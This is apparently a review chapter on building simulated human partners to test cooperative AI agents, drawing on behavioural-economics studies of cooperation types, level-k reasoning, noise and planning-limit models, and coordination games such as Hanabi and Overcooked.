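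A search through many types also turns up some failures by chance. Suppose an agent has the same true gap with 30 types and plays 10 games with each. With the same standard deviation of 20 points, the worst-looking type will appear about 13 points worse than it is. The remedy is to play new games with the types that look worst. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the results of such a search on separate tasks. In one study of 480 runs, a gain of 3.75 points on the searched tasks disappeared on the new ones.

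No two people play identically, so covering "every type" of partner requires a rule for which differences count. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) bases that rule on how the agent should respond to each partner. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and a minimum coverage set contains no policy that could be removed without losing that coverage. In the stag hunt, hare is the best response to a partner who chooses stag 5 per cent of the time and to one who chooses it 60 per cent of the time, so either partner is enough to test whether an agent wrongly chooses stag. Stag is the best response to a partner who chooses it 90 per cent of the time, and a population without such a partner omits a type the agent needs to handle.

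### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Economists have looked for types of cooperator in public goods games. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each player earns

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

Each contributed token costs the giver a net 0.6 but earns the group 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 instead of 20.

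In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others in their group, from 0 to 20. A die roll chose one person in each group whose answers would count, so the answers could cost real money.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who entered zero whatever the others gave. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which their contributions roughly matched the others' up to 10 tokens and then fell. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

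Reasoning level and noise cannot explain this pattern, just as they could not in the earlier game where one player could give up a point to help another. A selfish player loses 0.6 for each token given, however much the others give. A fixed concern for the others' earnings doesn't explain the pattern either, because whether it makes giving worthwhile doesn't depend on how much they give. The modeller has to add reciprocity or a concern for fairness to reproduce the type that made up half of this sample.

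Even conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the others in their group, and only four of the 22 matched them exactly. Simulated partners that also give slightly less could expose a fault that self-play hides. Suppose an agent starts by giving 20 tokens and then copies its partner's last contribution. Paired with a copy of itself, it gives 20 forever, but with a partner who gives 80 per cent of what the agent last gave, contributions shrink by a fifth at each exchange and are below 7 after five exchanges. An agent that gives generously to encourage a hump-shaped partner would, past a certain point, get less in return.

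Replications have also found that conditional cooperation is the most common pattern and that free riding is frequent. The exact shares depend on how researchers define each type. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) classed a quarter of their participants as a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators. The original sample of 44 was also small enough to miss rare types.

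### Consistent types across games

A person who cooperates in one game may not cooperate in another. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues tested this with 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona (*Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, 2016). Each played 13 to 18 rounds, with a new partner every time. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and mutual defection 5, but the payoffs for a lone cooperator and a lone defector changed each round.

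The payoffs produced four kinds of game. Defecting always earns more in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating always earns more in the harmony game. In the stag hunt, a player earns more by making the same choice as their partner, and in the snowdrift game, by making the opposite choice. The researchers calculated how often each person cooperated in each kind of game, then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar rates.

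| Type | Share of people | Approximate rule | Where they cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | Don't finish behind the partner | Some harmony games |
| Pessimist | 21% | Get the best worst case | Harmony and snowdrift |
| Optimist | 20% | Go for the highest payoff | Harmony and stag hunt |
| Trustful | 17% | Cooperate | Almost everywhere |
| Undefined | 12% | Choose at random | About half of the time |

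When the researchers shuffled choices between people, the groups vanished, so individuals seem to be consistent. The groups also illustrate the earlier worry that a model can match average behaviour without matching any individual. Under the rules in the table, 43 per cent of people would choose stag in a stag hunt, close to the 46 per cent observed. But that average combines optimists and trustful people, who usually choose stag, with pessimists and envious people, who usually don't.

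The noisy population built earlier for the stag hunt contains no reliable stag hunters. Its three levels choose stag 50, 27 and 10 per cent of the time, so hare is the best response to all three. An agent that always chooses hare would look faultless when tested with this population. But it would earn 7 instead of a possible 10 with an optimist or a trustful partner, and these two types made up 37 per cent of the people in the Barcelona study.

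Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues also concluded that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models do not fit their types. The undefined group resembles level 0, so a level-1 player should choose the best response to it. Such a player would cooperate in every harmony game, in no prisoner's dilemma, and in about half of the stag hunts and snowdrift games, depending on the payoffs. No group played this way. The evidence is not conclusive, because each person made only about three choices in each kind of game, so the algorithm could have placed some level-1 players with the optimists and others with the pessimists.

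The envious group is harder to explain with level and noise. In a harmony game, cooperating pays more whatever the partner does, so a selfish player at any level above 0 should cooperate, apart from mistakes. The envious players gave up points when cooperating could have left them behind their partner. An agent that assumes its partner will always accept a plan that benefits both could fail badly with such people. However, some of these players may have misunderstood the game, and the study does not establish how many.

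### Societies that punish cooperators

Both of those studies took place in a single European city. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. In one version, players could see what the others had given and pay 1 token to take 3 from any of them.

In every city, some people punished players who had given as much as they did or more. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in cities such as Muscat and Athens, people punished these players about as harshly as those who gave less. Revenge is a likely reason, because people who were punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. The researchers also suggest that some people want to do better than others, dislike generous players making them look bad, or object to anyone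 who stands out.

The effect on cooperation was large. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the tokens in Athens to 90 per cent in Boston. Without punishment, Melbourne had the lowest average of any city, at 4.9 tokens, but its average rose to 14.1 with punishment. In Athens, the average was 6.4 tokens without punishment and 5.7 with it. Balliet and Van Lange later reviewed 83 studies from 18 societies and found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies with high trust.

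An agent tested only with partners like those in Melbourne might learn to treat a penalty as a sign that it had contributed too little. If it then met a partner who punished generosity, it would respond by giving more and might receive further penalties. Recruiting more people in Melbourne would do little to reveal the problem. Most earlier research on punishment came from places where people rarely punished cooperators, so a model fitted to it would also have missed this behaviour.

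The 16 groups don't cover the full range of any society either. Herrmann and colleagues chose students of similar age and social background to make differences between cities easier to interpret, but this removed much of the variation within each society.

### Describing people by a few traits

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, tried to cover human variation on a much larger scale, using 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people from more than 35 countries. The data cover ten roles in eight games, including both sides of a bargaining game, a public goods game, the number-guessing game and a test of risk-taking.

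The researchers describe a person by rating up to five traits from 1 to 5: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Three traits give 5³ = 125 possible types, and five give 3,125. The researchers then give GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, a description of a player, such as altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5, followed by the rules of a game. The model chooses an action, and the researchers collect ten choices for each type and role.

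#### Matching whole groups

For each role, Jackson and colleagues looked for the mixture of types whose choices best matched the human distribution. They measured the mismatch as the average distance choices would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough to match most of the distributions closely. Adding altruism and fairness usually helped only a little. The number-guessing game was the clearest exception.

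A good match is weaker evidence of coverage than it may seem, because the researchers chose new weights for each role, and a mixture of 125 types can fit many distributions of choices as long as some type makes each common choice. The match shows that those choices are present in the modelled population, but not that any one type behaves like the same person from one game to the next.

#### Matching individuals

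The researchers tested this with the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. They assigned each person a single type and measured the average difference between the person's choices and the type's, as a share of each game's range. With no traits in the instruction, the median difference was 28.8 per cent. One trait reduced it to 13.2 per cent, and the improvement levelled off after three traits.

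Types with up to five traits matched 1,286 of the 1,734 people with an error of 10 per cent or less, which is at most $10 when dividing $100. The remaining 448 people, or 26 per cent of the total, matched no type. Nearly 70 per cent of the matched people needed no more than two traits.

The best-fitting types fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. One contained risk-averse people who cared about fairness, another contained strategic risk-seekers, and the largest contained people who were moderate on every trait. But the clusters also include the 448 unmatched people, a quarter of the total, who behaved quite differently from any available type and were assigned to the one that fit least badly. A developer who built one partner for each cluster would therefore appear to have covered everybody but would not have represented this quarter well.

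Jackson and colleagues also tested whether a type could predict a person's choice in a game they had not used to select that type. As a benchmark, they trained a machine-learning model on other people's choices in the omitted game. The table shows the types' average prediction error compared with this benchmark.

| Prediction | Error relative to the trained benchmark |
|---|---|
| Trained benchmark | 1.00 |
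| Best trait-based type | 1.11 |
| Choice of a randomly drawn person | 1.43 |
| Random number | 1.73 |

The types come close to the benchmark without using any human choices from the omitted game. However, their score of 1.11 is somewhat optimistic because the number of traits was chosen separately for each game after seeing which gave the lowest error. A randomly drawn person is also an easy standard to beat. If people's choices were spread evenly over a game's range, a random draw would have an error one third larger than guessing the median for everyone. The median guess would then score about 1.07, slightly better than the types. Unlike the types, it needs data from the omitted game, but the comparison suggests that much of the types' success could come from predicting typical behaviour rather than individual differences.

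#### The language model and the classroom

The trait names shouldn't be taken literally, because the language model turns them into behaviour in ways that nobody can inspect. Jackson and colleagues checked this with traits unrelated to the games, such as a preference for the colour orange or the amount of milk in coffee. Even a single unrelated trait improved the match, because changing its level made the model's choices vary. The economic traits did better once the researchers used two or more traits.

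They also repeated part of the analysis with four newer models, where the traits' effects correlated strongly with those in GPT-4.1 (0.83 to 0.88). Strategic sophistication, the trait closest to a reasoning level, was the main exception. It consistently lowered guesses in the number-guessing game, but its effects elsewhere were weaker and varied between models. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) add in *BehaviorBench* that accuracy about individuals and accuracy about the spread of a population do not always occur together, so a developer has to check both.

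The human data come mostly from university classes, and many of the students played without payment. The sample is large, but people who left education early, older people and users under real pressure are probably rare in it. Of the participants, 55,022 played only one role, so the individual results are based on about 2 per cent of the full sample.

### What reasoning level and noise leave out

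Motives and culture account for several of the missing types, and conventions account for others. In the corridor game, two players pass if both step left or both step right. A level-1 player who expects a random partner earns the same on average on either side, so noisy choice gives each side a probability of one half, whatever the precision. The same holds at every higher level, so no mixture of levels and noise includes people who always keep left, as real people may. The modeller can add them by giving level-0 players a habit, but has to find out from data which habits exist.

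Skill is also different from precision. In a quantal response model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. But a new player who doesn't know that a soup needs three onions will make the same serious mistake every time until somebody corrects them.

Simulated partners also misrepresent lapses of attention when their mistakes at each step are independent. If a simulated cook has a 5 per cent chance of standing still by mistake at each step, the chance that it does so for 20 steps in a row is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. A person looking at a phone can easily stand still that long. An agent that waits forever for a distracted partner could therefore pass a huge number of tests with these simulated cooks and then fail with the first person who is distracted. Slow or inaccurate physical control causes similar problems in tasks with continuous movement.

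A developer can add these differences to a reasoning-based population. Three levels of reasoning, three amounts of noise, four motives, two conventions and three degrees of skill give 216 combinations, few enough to test them all. But some combinations may describe nobody, so failures with those partners could be false alarms. For example, Jackson and colleagues found no cluster of people who were both highly risk-averse and highly strategic.

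Paglieri and colleagues tested whether aiming for variety has to produce unrealistic people. They evolved a program that writes descriptions of simulated people for a language model, selecting versions that produced a wide variety. They compared 100 of these simulated people with 1,000 real ones on a personality questionnaire not used in the selection. The simulated people covered 62.9 per cent of the human range, while a collection based on US demographic statistics covered 51.5 per cent and matched the human proportions less well. Of the 100 simulated people, 98 per cent fell within the range of real answers.

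Variety and realism therefore need not conflict, at least on a questionnaire. The modelled population still falls well short of a separate sample of real people, which covered 91.1 per cent by the same method. A similar comparison would be useful for reasoning-based partners, using choices in games instead of questionnaire answers.

### Whether the unmatched people matter most

Some of the 448 unmatched people may have failed to match for trivial reasons, so they are not necessarily the people a stress test needs. Suppose someone plays five games and a type predicts four of the choices perfectly. In the fifth, the number-guessing game, the person carelessly enters 100 where the type enters 30. That single 70 per cent error raises the average error to 14 per cent, which leaves the person unmatched, even though the guess is weak evidence of how they would share a kitchen with an agent.

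Others may have stable habits that the traits do not describe. Each person made at most one choice in each role, so the data are not enough to distinguish these people from those who were careless once. Fischbacher and colleagues had participants fill in a second, hypothetical table after the experiment, and their answers were almost identical to those in the first. Unusual behaviour can therefore be deliberate, although repeating an answer on the same day is a fairly easy test of consistency.

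An agent can also fail with people who match a simulated type. In the bargaining game, one player proposes how to divide $100, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose the type accepts $40 or more and the person accepts only $50 or more. The difference is 10 per cent of the range, small enough to count as a match. An agent that learned to offer $45 would earn $55 with the simulated partner and nothing with the person.

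A developer could test coverage better by having the unmatched people play the same games again. If they repeat their choices, the developer can build partners directly from those choices and see whether these partners call for a different best response. Without that information, an agent's average gap over everyone is very uncertain. If the gap averages 5 points with the matched people and anywhere from 0 to 50 with the unmatched quarter, the overall average could be between 3.7 and 16.6.

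## Turning a one-shot choice rule into a partner for a long task

Laboratory models mostly predict a single choice from a small table of payoffs. A simulated cook must choose one of six actions at each of 400 steps, and the points for a good choice may not arrive until dozens of steps later. The modeller can't write out a payoff table for whole policies, because even a task with ten situations and six actions has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, deterministic policies.

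Applying the models one step at a time can remove the behaviour of interest. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more in the current round, so a player above level 0 who considers only that round will never cooperate. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) instead defines levels over whole plans. In the experiment, 394 students played 25 repeated games. Before each game, they chose one of ten plans, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how common each plan was.

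In the first game, 15 per cent of the students fitted only level 1, 20 per cent fitted only level 2, and 35 per cent fitted both. By the last game, the shares were 8, 33 and 26 per cent. About a third fitted neither level in either game, although the researchers had set the margin of error to maximise the number of students who fitted exactly one. The approach works because students could read and compare all ten plans. Nobody can list every plan for a kitchen, so a modeller has to build plans from smaller choices.

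### The construction

A modeller can build a population of partners in five steps.

1. Choose a level-0 policy.
2. Compute each higher level as a response to the level below or to a mixture of all lower levels. In a small task, a program can search ahead through the possible actions. In a large one, it can learn each response by practising with the levels below.
3. Add choice noise, for example with the logit formula.
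4. Draw a level, a precision and any other settings for each partner, and keep them fixed for the whole game.
5. Compare the partners' play with recordings of people that played no part in the earlier steps.

Li and colleagues used a formula of this kind for drivers. With a precision λ added, the probability that a level-k player takes action a in situation s is

πₖ(a | s) = e^(λ · Qₖ(s, a)) / Σ e^(λ · Qₖ(s, b))

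where the sum runs over all available actions b. Qₖ(s, a) is the most reward that the player can expect over the next N steps after taking action a, if the other player is at level k − 1.

The formula looks like the one for a single choice, but its settings have different effects in a long task. Li and colleagues used a planning horizon of three steps. In Overcooked, a soup takes 20 steps to cook, so a cook with that horizon would expect no reward for putting an onion in the pot. All actions would often have the same value, so the cook would choose at random. The modeller has to extend the horizon or add a bonus for useful intermediate actions, and the bonus is a further assumption about what people want.

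The precision, λ, causes a similar problem. Suppose a good team serves a 20-point soup every 40 steps, so each wasted step loses about half a point. With λ = 0.5, the value used earlier for the stag hunt, a cook choosing between a useful step and a wasted one would choose the wasted one 1/(1 + e^0.25), or 44 per cent, of the time. People are not that careless, so the modeller has to raise λ, but cannot tell from laboratory estimates by how much.

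### Why level 0 matters so much

Because every higher level builds on level 0, a poor choice of level-0 rule affects the whole population. Even the instruction "choose at random" can mean two different things in a long task. In one version of Gill and Rosokha's game, each player earns 48 points a round if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. Each round has a 75 per cent chance of leading to another, so games last four rounds on average.

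If the level-0 player tosses a coin every round, the other player can't influence its later moves, so the best response is to defect every round, which earns 150 points per game. If the level-0 player instead picks one of the ten plans at random and keeps to it, defecting every round earns only 131 points, while cooperating until the level-0 player first defects earns 159. Level-1 players would never cooperate in the first case, but in the second they would have good reason to start by cooperating.

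Thinking more steps ahead doesn't necessarily correct a bad starting point. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) shows that, whatever the level-0 rule, level-k choices survive k rounds of removing actions that no reasonable belief about others could justify. In the number-guessing game, this removes high guesses until only zero is left, but in the corridor game it never removes either side. If level 0 always steps left, so does every other level.

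The choice of level-0 behavior can also affect which levels are cautious and which are aggressive. Li and colleagues' level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary obstacles, which makes level-1 drivers cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive. A level-0 driver who always gave way would probably reverse this pattern.

Level 0 is usually assumed to play at random, but this assumption can miss differences between games. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes two three-player games for which a random level 0 gives the same predictions in both games at every level, yet people played the two games significantly differently.

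Wright and Leyton-Brown describe two attempts to observe level 0 directly in the number-guessing game, with different results. In one, Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman pushed people to choose quickly and then let them revise their guess. The early guesses did not differ significantly from random numbers. In the other, Burchardi and Penczynski had teammates send each other written arguments for a guess. The level-0 players' arguments did not suggest random play, and the starting points that more strategic players attributed to others were close to what level-0 players had proposed. A developer could run the second experiment with pairs of cooks before a game.

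The answer may still apply to only one task. Wright and Leyton-Brown also describe a study of three games with strategically equivalent options, in which people had to match each other's choices, avoid matching them, or play hide and seek. No single combination of level-0 choice and mix of levels could explain the results of all three games.

Another option is to learn level 0 from recordings of people, but the learned rule may itself be strategic. GameNet already showed this risk, and *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) raises it too. Recorded cooks were responding to a teammate, so a clone of them is not really at level 0. A level-1 player trained with that clone is the same as the clone-trained agent that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019.

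### Starting from random play in Hanabi

Random play has an advantage when the goal is to avoid private conventions. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a level-0 player that chooses any legal move at random. Its hints reveal facts about the cards, such as which ones are red, but nothing about its intentions. A level-1 player paired with it therefore learns to rely on those facts, but has no reason to give useful hints because its partner ignores them. A level-2 player does have a reason, because its level-1 partner acts on hints. A level-3 player can then start to work out why its level-2 partner gave a particular hint.

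The researchers first trained five levels one after another, for 24 hours each. They then trained all five at the same time for 24 hours, regularly giving each level an updated copy of the one below. The table shows the level-5 player's average scores out of 25.

| Training | With level 4 from the same run | With level 4 from other runs | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 22.8 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
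| All levels together | 23.5 | 23.2 | 15.9 |

When the lower-level player stayed fixed during training, the higher-level player learned its quirks. The level-5 player lost all its points in 0.4 per cent of games with the level-4 player it had trained with, but in about 20 per cent of games with level-4 players from other runs. Training the levels simultaneously reduced the second figure to 0.6 per cent. Each level then practised with a partner that kept changing and was fairly random at first, so it met more situations and could rely less on arbitrary signals. Training one level at a time, which follows the definition of level-k literally, could therefore reintroduce the private conventions that a random level 0 is supposed to prevent.

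Cui and colleagues also trained an agent to respond to every level of the hierarchy, with more practice at the top levels. It averaged 16.6 points with the human clone, compared with 8.6 for an Other-Play agent. The hierarchy is therefore useful for training agents, but this doesn't show that its levels resemble people. In laboratory games, most people fit level 1 or 2. In Hanabi, two level-1 players from the simultaneous training averaged 4 points, and two level-2 players averaged 15. The experienced human pairs whose games Dizdarević and colleagues released averaged 23.4. A simulated population that matched the laboratory proportions of each level would therefore consist mostly of very weak players.

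### Starting from fixed conventions

A population built on random play contains few partners that stick to a particular way of doing things. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) starts with such partners instead. Its level-0 players come from separate self-play runs, and each follows one convention whatever its teammate does. Each level-1 player is a follower trained with only some of these conventions. The level-2 agent trains with both groups.

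The paper compares this to two strangers looking for a common language. One may speak only French, while the other speaks French and some German. Someone who always adopts the first language they hear will manage to communicate, but may miss a language that both speak better. The level-2 agent has to find out which conventions its partner can follow and steer towards the best one.

To limit what each follower can do, the researchers rank the level-0 players by self-play score, choose several as ceilings, and train each follower only with players that score no higher than its ceiling. Some followers therefore never learn the best convention, and an agent that keeps using it with them will lose points.

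Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in two simple games. In one, players repeatedly try to choose the same action, and in the other, they move around a plane and try to meet at the same landmark. The table shows results for the versions in which some conventions are worth more than others. Each score is a percentage of the best possible score with the same partner.

| Training method | Same action, fixed partners | Same action, followers | Landmarks, fixed partners | Landmarks, followers |
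|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConventionPlay | 60 | 75 | 96 | 89 |
| Practice with fixed conventions only | 48 | 65 | 93 | 79 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 47 | 64 | 94 | 74 |
| Cui and colleagues' method, adapted | 42 | 59 | 94 | 81 |

In the landmark game, the ConventionPlay agent headed first for the most valuable landmark and then for the second most valuable. A follower that could go there switched to join it. With a fixed partner, the agent gave up and went to the partner's landmark. When all conventions were worth the same, it had little or no advantage with followers. It also did poorly with a copy of itself in the action game, scoring 60 per cent compared with 92 per cent for the adapted Hanabi method, possibly because both copies were trying to lead.

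The comparison does not show which level 0 is better, because the researchers gave the adapted method their own fixed conventions instead of random play. The test followers were also built the same way as the agent's practice partners, and no people took part. Still, a follower with a limited repertoire is a useful test partner because, unlike one that never changes, it can expose an agent that settles for the first workable arrangement.

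### Making errors consistent

Both methods leave open how a partner should make mistakes. Adding fresh noise at every step makes each mistake independent of the last, but people often repeat theirs. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, contrast two ways to model imperfect choice. The usual one gives each possible sequence of actions a probability that rises with its total reward:

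p(sequence) ∝ e^(β · total reward)

A larger β means fewer mistakes. Under this model, if the current situation is known, a person's earlier actions say nothing about the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same rule to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ e^(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the reward that policy π earns on average. A person then has one imperfect policy and keeps it, so earlier actions provide evidence about which policy it is.

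Suppose a commuter can take route A or the slightly faster route B. In one model, everyone takes A with probability 0.3 each day. In the other, a quarter of people usually take A, the rest usually take B, and everyone departs from habit 10 per cent of the time. Both models predict A with probability 0.3 on the first day. After a commuter has taken A four days in a row, the first model still predicts 0.3 for the fifth day, while the second predicts 0.9.

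A large task has too many possible policies to calculate the probability of each one, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that receives the current situation and a string of 1,000 random numbers. Each string produces a different policy, and the partner keeps the same string for the whole game. Training rewards the network for high scores and for variety between policies.

The researchers tested the method on recordings of people playing in three Overcooked kitchens. The model with fresh noise predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The new model, which updated its estimate of each person's policy during a game of about three minutes, did nearly as well as a clone trained on human games. However, people were standing still for most of the recorded actions. When the researchers left these out, the model with fresh noise predicted better than it had on the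 full data.

Agents that practised with partners from the new model also did better with a human proxy than agents that practised with the fresh-noise model. Surprisingly, giving the agents a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference. The researchers suspected that agents with memory were harder to train.

Predicting a person's play well after watching them is weaker evidence that the population is a good source of test partners, because it requires only that the population contain policies similar to that person's. The population could also contain many policies that no person follows, and a developer who drew partners at random would get those too.

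### Limiting how far a partner plans

Some mistakes happen because the right action is hard to find. Noise models that depend only on each action's value don't capture these mistakes. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star when the path to the orange one is hard to work out. That path may be no longer than an easy one, in which case its value is the same.

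Their model treats the amount of planning as a hidden quantity, b, such as the number of steps a person looks ahead:

π(a | s) = Σ p(b | i) · π_b(a | s)

Here π_b is the policy of someone who stops planning after b steps, and p(b | i) is how often person or group i plans for b steps. The sum runs over all values of b. Fitting the model means finding the p(b | i) that makes the recorded actions most likely. Fitting is practical for planning methods that improve an answer step by step, because one long search also produces the answers of all the shorter ones.

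The first test of the model used mazes and five simulated players who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. The model predicted 44 per cent of their actions, compared with 20 per cent for a noise model. The players followed the model's rules, so this shows only that the method can recover planning limits when its assumptions are true.

The gains in predicting people's choices were small. In chess, the model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.6 per cent for a search of fixed length and 42.1 per cent for a network that imitated human moves without searching. The estimated amount of planning was more informative, since it rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. A partner that always plans equally far ahead would therefore miss some of the variation in one person's play.

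The third test was a cooperative game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it. Planning here means working out how the other person will interpret a word, much like moving up a level. The model's accuracy was 84.0 per cent, hardly better than the 83.3 per cent for a listener who takes words literally. But under the model, the least successful pairs came out as entirely literal and the better ones as a mixture.

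In a kitchen, a partner with limited planning might cook well alone but fail to see that passing an onion across the counter would save walking later. It would make this mistake wherever the benefit was several steps away, and an agent could help by starting the exchange itself. A partner with random noise would pass onions unpredictably, giving the agent no pattern to learn.

### Timing

A teammate can also learn something from a pause. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) studies this with a card game called The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. A player's only clue to the partner's cards is how long the partner waits.

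The researchers tested 150 people, each with one of five simple programs as a partner. One program chose at random every second whether to play. Two linear programs waited for a time proportional to the gap between their lowest card, a, and the last card played, c:

waiting time = τ · (a − c)

with τ set to half a second at the start. The other two used Bayes' rule to estimate whether they held the lower card, and played once they were 85 per cent sure. They assumed that a partner whose lowest card was k would still be waiting after t seconds with probability

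e^(−(t / (τ · (k − c)))²)

Suppose each player has one card left, the last card played was 10, and the program holds 40. The linear program waits 15 seconds. The Bayesian program starts with a 67 per cent chance that its card is the lower one, because 60 of the 89 cards its partner might hold are higher. Each second that the partner doesn't play makes a low card less likely, and the program's estimate reaches 85 per cent after about 8 seconds. One linear and one Bayesian program also adjusted τ to their partner's speed.

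People generally balanced speed and accuracy best with the Bayesian partners. A Bayesian strategy also best described people's own timing with three of the five partners, while a constant waiting time fitted better for the random partner and the non-adjusting linear one. People improved with practice. Between the first and last thirds of their cards, their error rate fell from 18.8 to 12.6 per cent with the adjusting linear partner and from 14.6 to 10.7 per cent with the adjusting Bayesian one. The partners' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the improvement came mainly from the people.

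With the same partners, a text-based version of GPT-6 made fewer errors than people at the start, but its error rate with the adjusting linear partner fell only from 9.5 to 9.4 per cent. AI agents that operated the game on a screen could match people's success rate but took much longer.

These results suggest that a realistic partner needs a rule for when to act as well as for what to do. If a simulated cook stands still only through random error, an agent that learns from its pauses will learn nothing useful about people. But copying a timing rule from this study would be risky. No people played with each other, and the best description of a person's timing depended on the partner, so a simulated person with one fixed strategy could be accurate with one agent but not another.

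### Checking the finished partner

Once a modeller has chosen a new level 0, amount of noise and planning depth, the laboratory results no longer show how well the partner matches human behaviour. The completeness scores of 82 and 86 per cent were each measured for a particular formula with particular settings, in games with two options. For long tasks, researchers have often chosen settings because they worked. Laidlaw and Dragan used the most noise that did not reduce scores to nearly zero, and Yang and colleagues set their partners' timing after a pilot study. These are sensible ways to choose settings, but they do not ensure that the partner makes the kinds of mistakes people make.

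The modeller therefore has to check the finished partner against people doing the task. In Overcooked, a program can score well at predicting people's next action by predicting that they will stand still, so the partner should also play whole games. The modeller can then compare its pauses, routes and share of the work with those of real players. Some of the recordings of real players should show them with AI teammates, because people may behave differently with human ones.

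This check requires recordings of the task, which reduces one of the main advantages over behaviour cloning. It should still take less data than training a clone, because the modeller has only a few settings to adjust. But three options each for level 0, noise and planning depth give 27 populations, and the one that best matches a few recorded games may do so by luck. The modeller needs new games to confirm the choice.

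A developer without any recordings can run the agent with all 27 populations. If a failure appears in only one population, that population's settings may have caused it. A failure that appears in most of them depends less on the modeller's guesses and is a better candidate for a trial with people.

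## Whether the models carry over to new games and to machine partners

A developer who tests an agent with all 27 populations still relies on models that researchers fitted to other tasks. Nearly all of the laboratory data also come from people playing with people, whereas a simulated partner represents a person working with a machine. A model could remain accurate on a new task but not for people working with machines, or the reverse.

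### From one set of lotteries to another

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when researchers fit it to one group of people and use it on another. They gathered data on 44 groups from 14 papers. For each lottery, which had two possible prizes, participants had named the sure payment they considered equally good. The researchers compared two economic models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression. Expected utility has one parameter, for caution about risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and allows for people who misjudge probabilities or treat losses differently from gains. The machine-learning methods contain no theory of how people value risk.

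Within a single group, both machine-learning methods predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, though not by much. On average, the error of prospect theory was 1.06 times that of the random forest. The researchers then fitted each method to one group, tested it on another, and calculated

normalised transfer error = error in the new group / lowest error of any method fitted to the new group itself

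A value of 1 means nothing was lost. Across all pairs of groups, the middle 90 per cent of values ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest sometimes transferred as well as prospect theory, but its bad cases were much worse.

The economic models had an advantage mainly when the new group faced different lotteries. In one study of 30 countries, 29 groups had priced the same 27 lotteries, and all the methods transferred about equally well. Andrews and colleagues give an example in which people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility, fitted to this one answer, estimates how cautious they are and predicts that they will value a 10 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise, at just under $11. A decision tree fitted to the same answer predicts $3 again, although this lottery never pays less than $10.

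A clone of human play resembles the machine-learning methods here. These results give no reason to prefer a reasoning-based partner to a clone when new users play in the same kitchen, but they do give one when the kitchen is new, because the clone has to extrapolate. This is an inference, since the evidence comes from lotteries, where nobody has to predict what anyone else will do. The machine-learning methods also trailed by less when the researchers trained them on three groups instead of one, so a clone trained in many kitchens might close much of the gap.

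### From one game to another

The direct evidence from games is mixed. Liang describes how Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to find games in which the level-1 model would predict badly, and then had people play them. The model did predict badly in those games, although it had predicted existing experiments very well. Experimenters may tend to choose games that share some structure, so testing a model on held-out games from the same experiments can make it look more general than it is. The level-1 model with risk aversion has done better, continuing to predict well in new data from other games, including in a later analysis by Külpmann and Kuzmics.

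Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, ran a much larger test on games that nobody had played before. They started with the 11–20 game, which Arad and Rubinstein devised to study levels of reasoning. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, and so on.

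Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions for the language model GPT-4o, most of them describing a range of reasoning levels. They weighted the instructions so that the mixture of answers matched the choices of 108 students. Nearly half of the weight went to an instruction to vary between levels 1, 2 and 3. They also built a mixture of agents that each picked one fixed number, and it matched the students' choices perfectly. On two variants of the game, the level-based mixture predicted choices much better than GPT-4o without instructions, but the fixed-number mixture predicted them worse.

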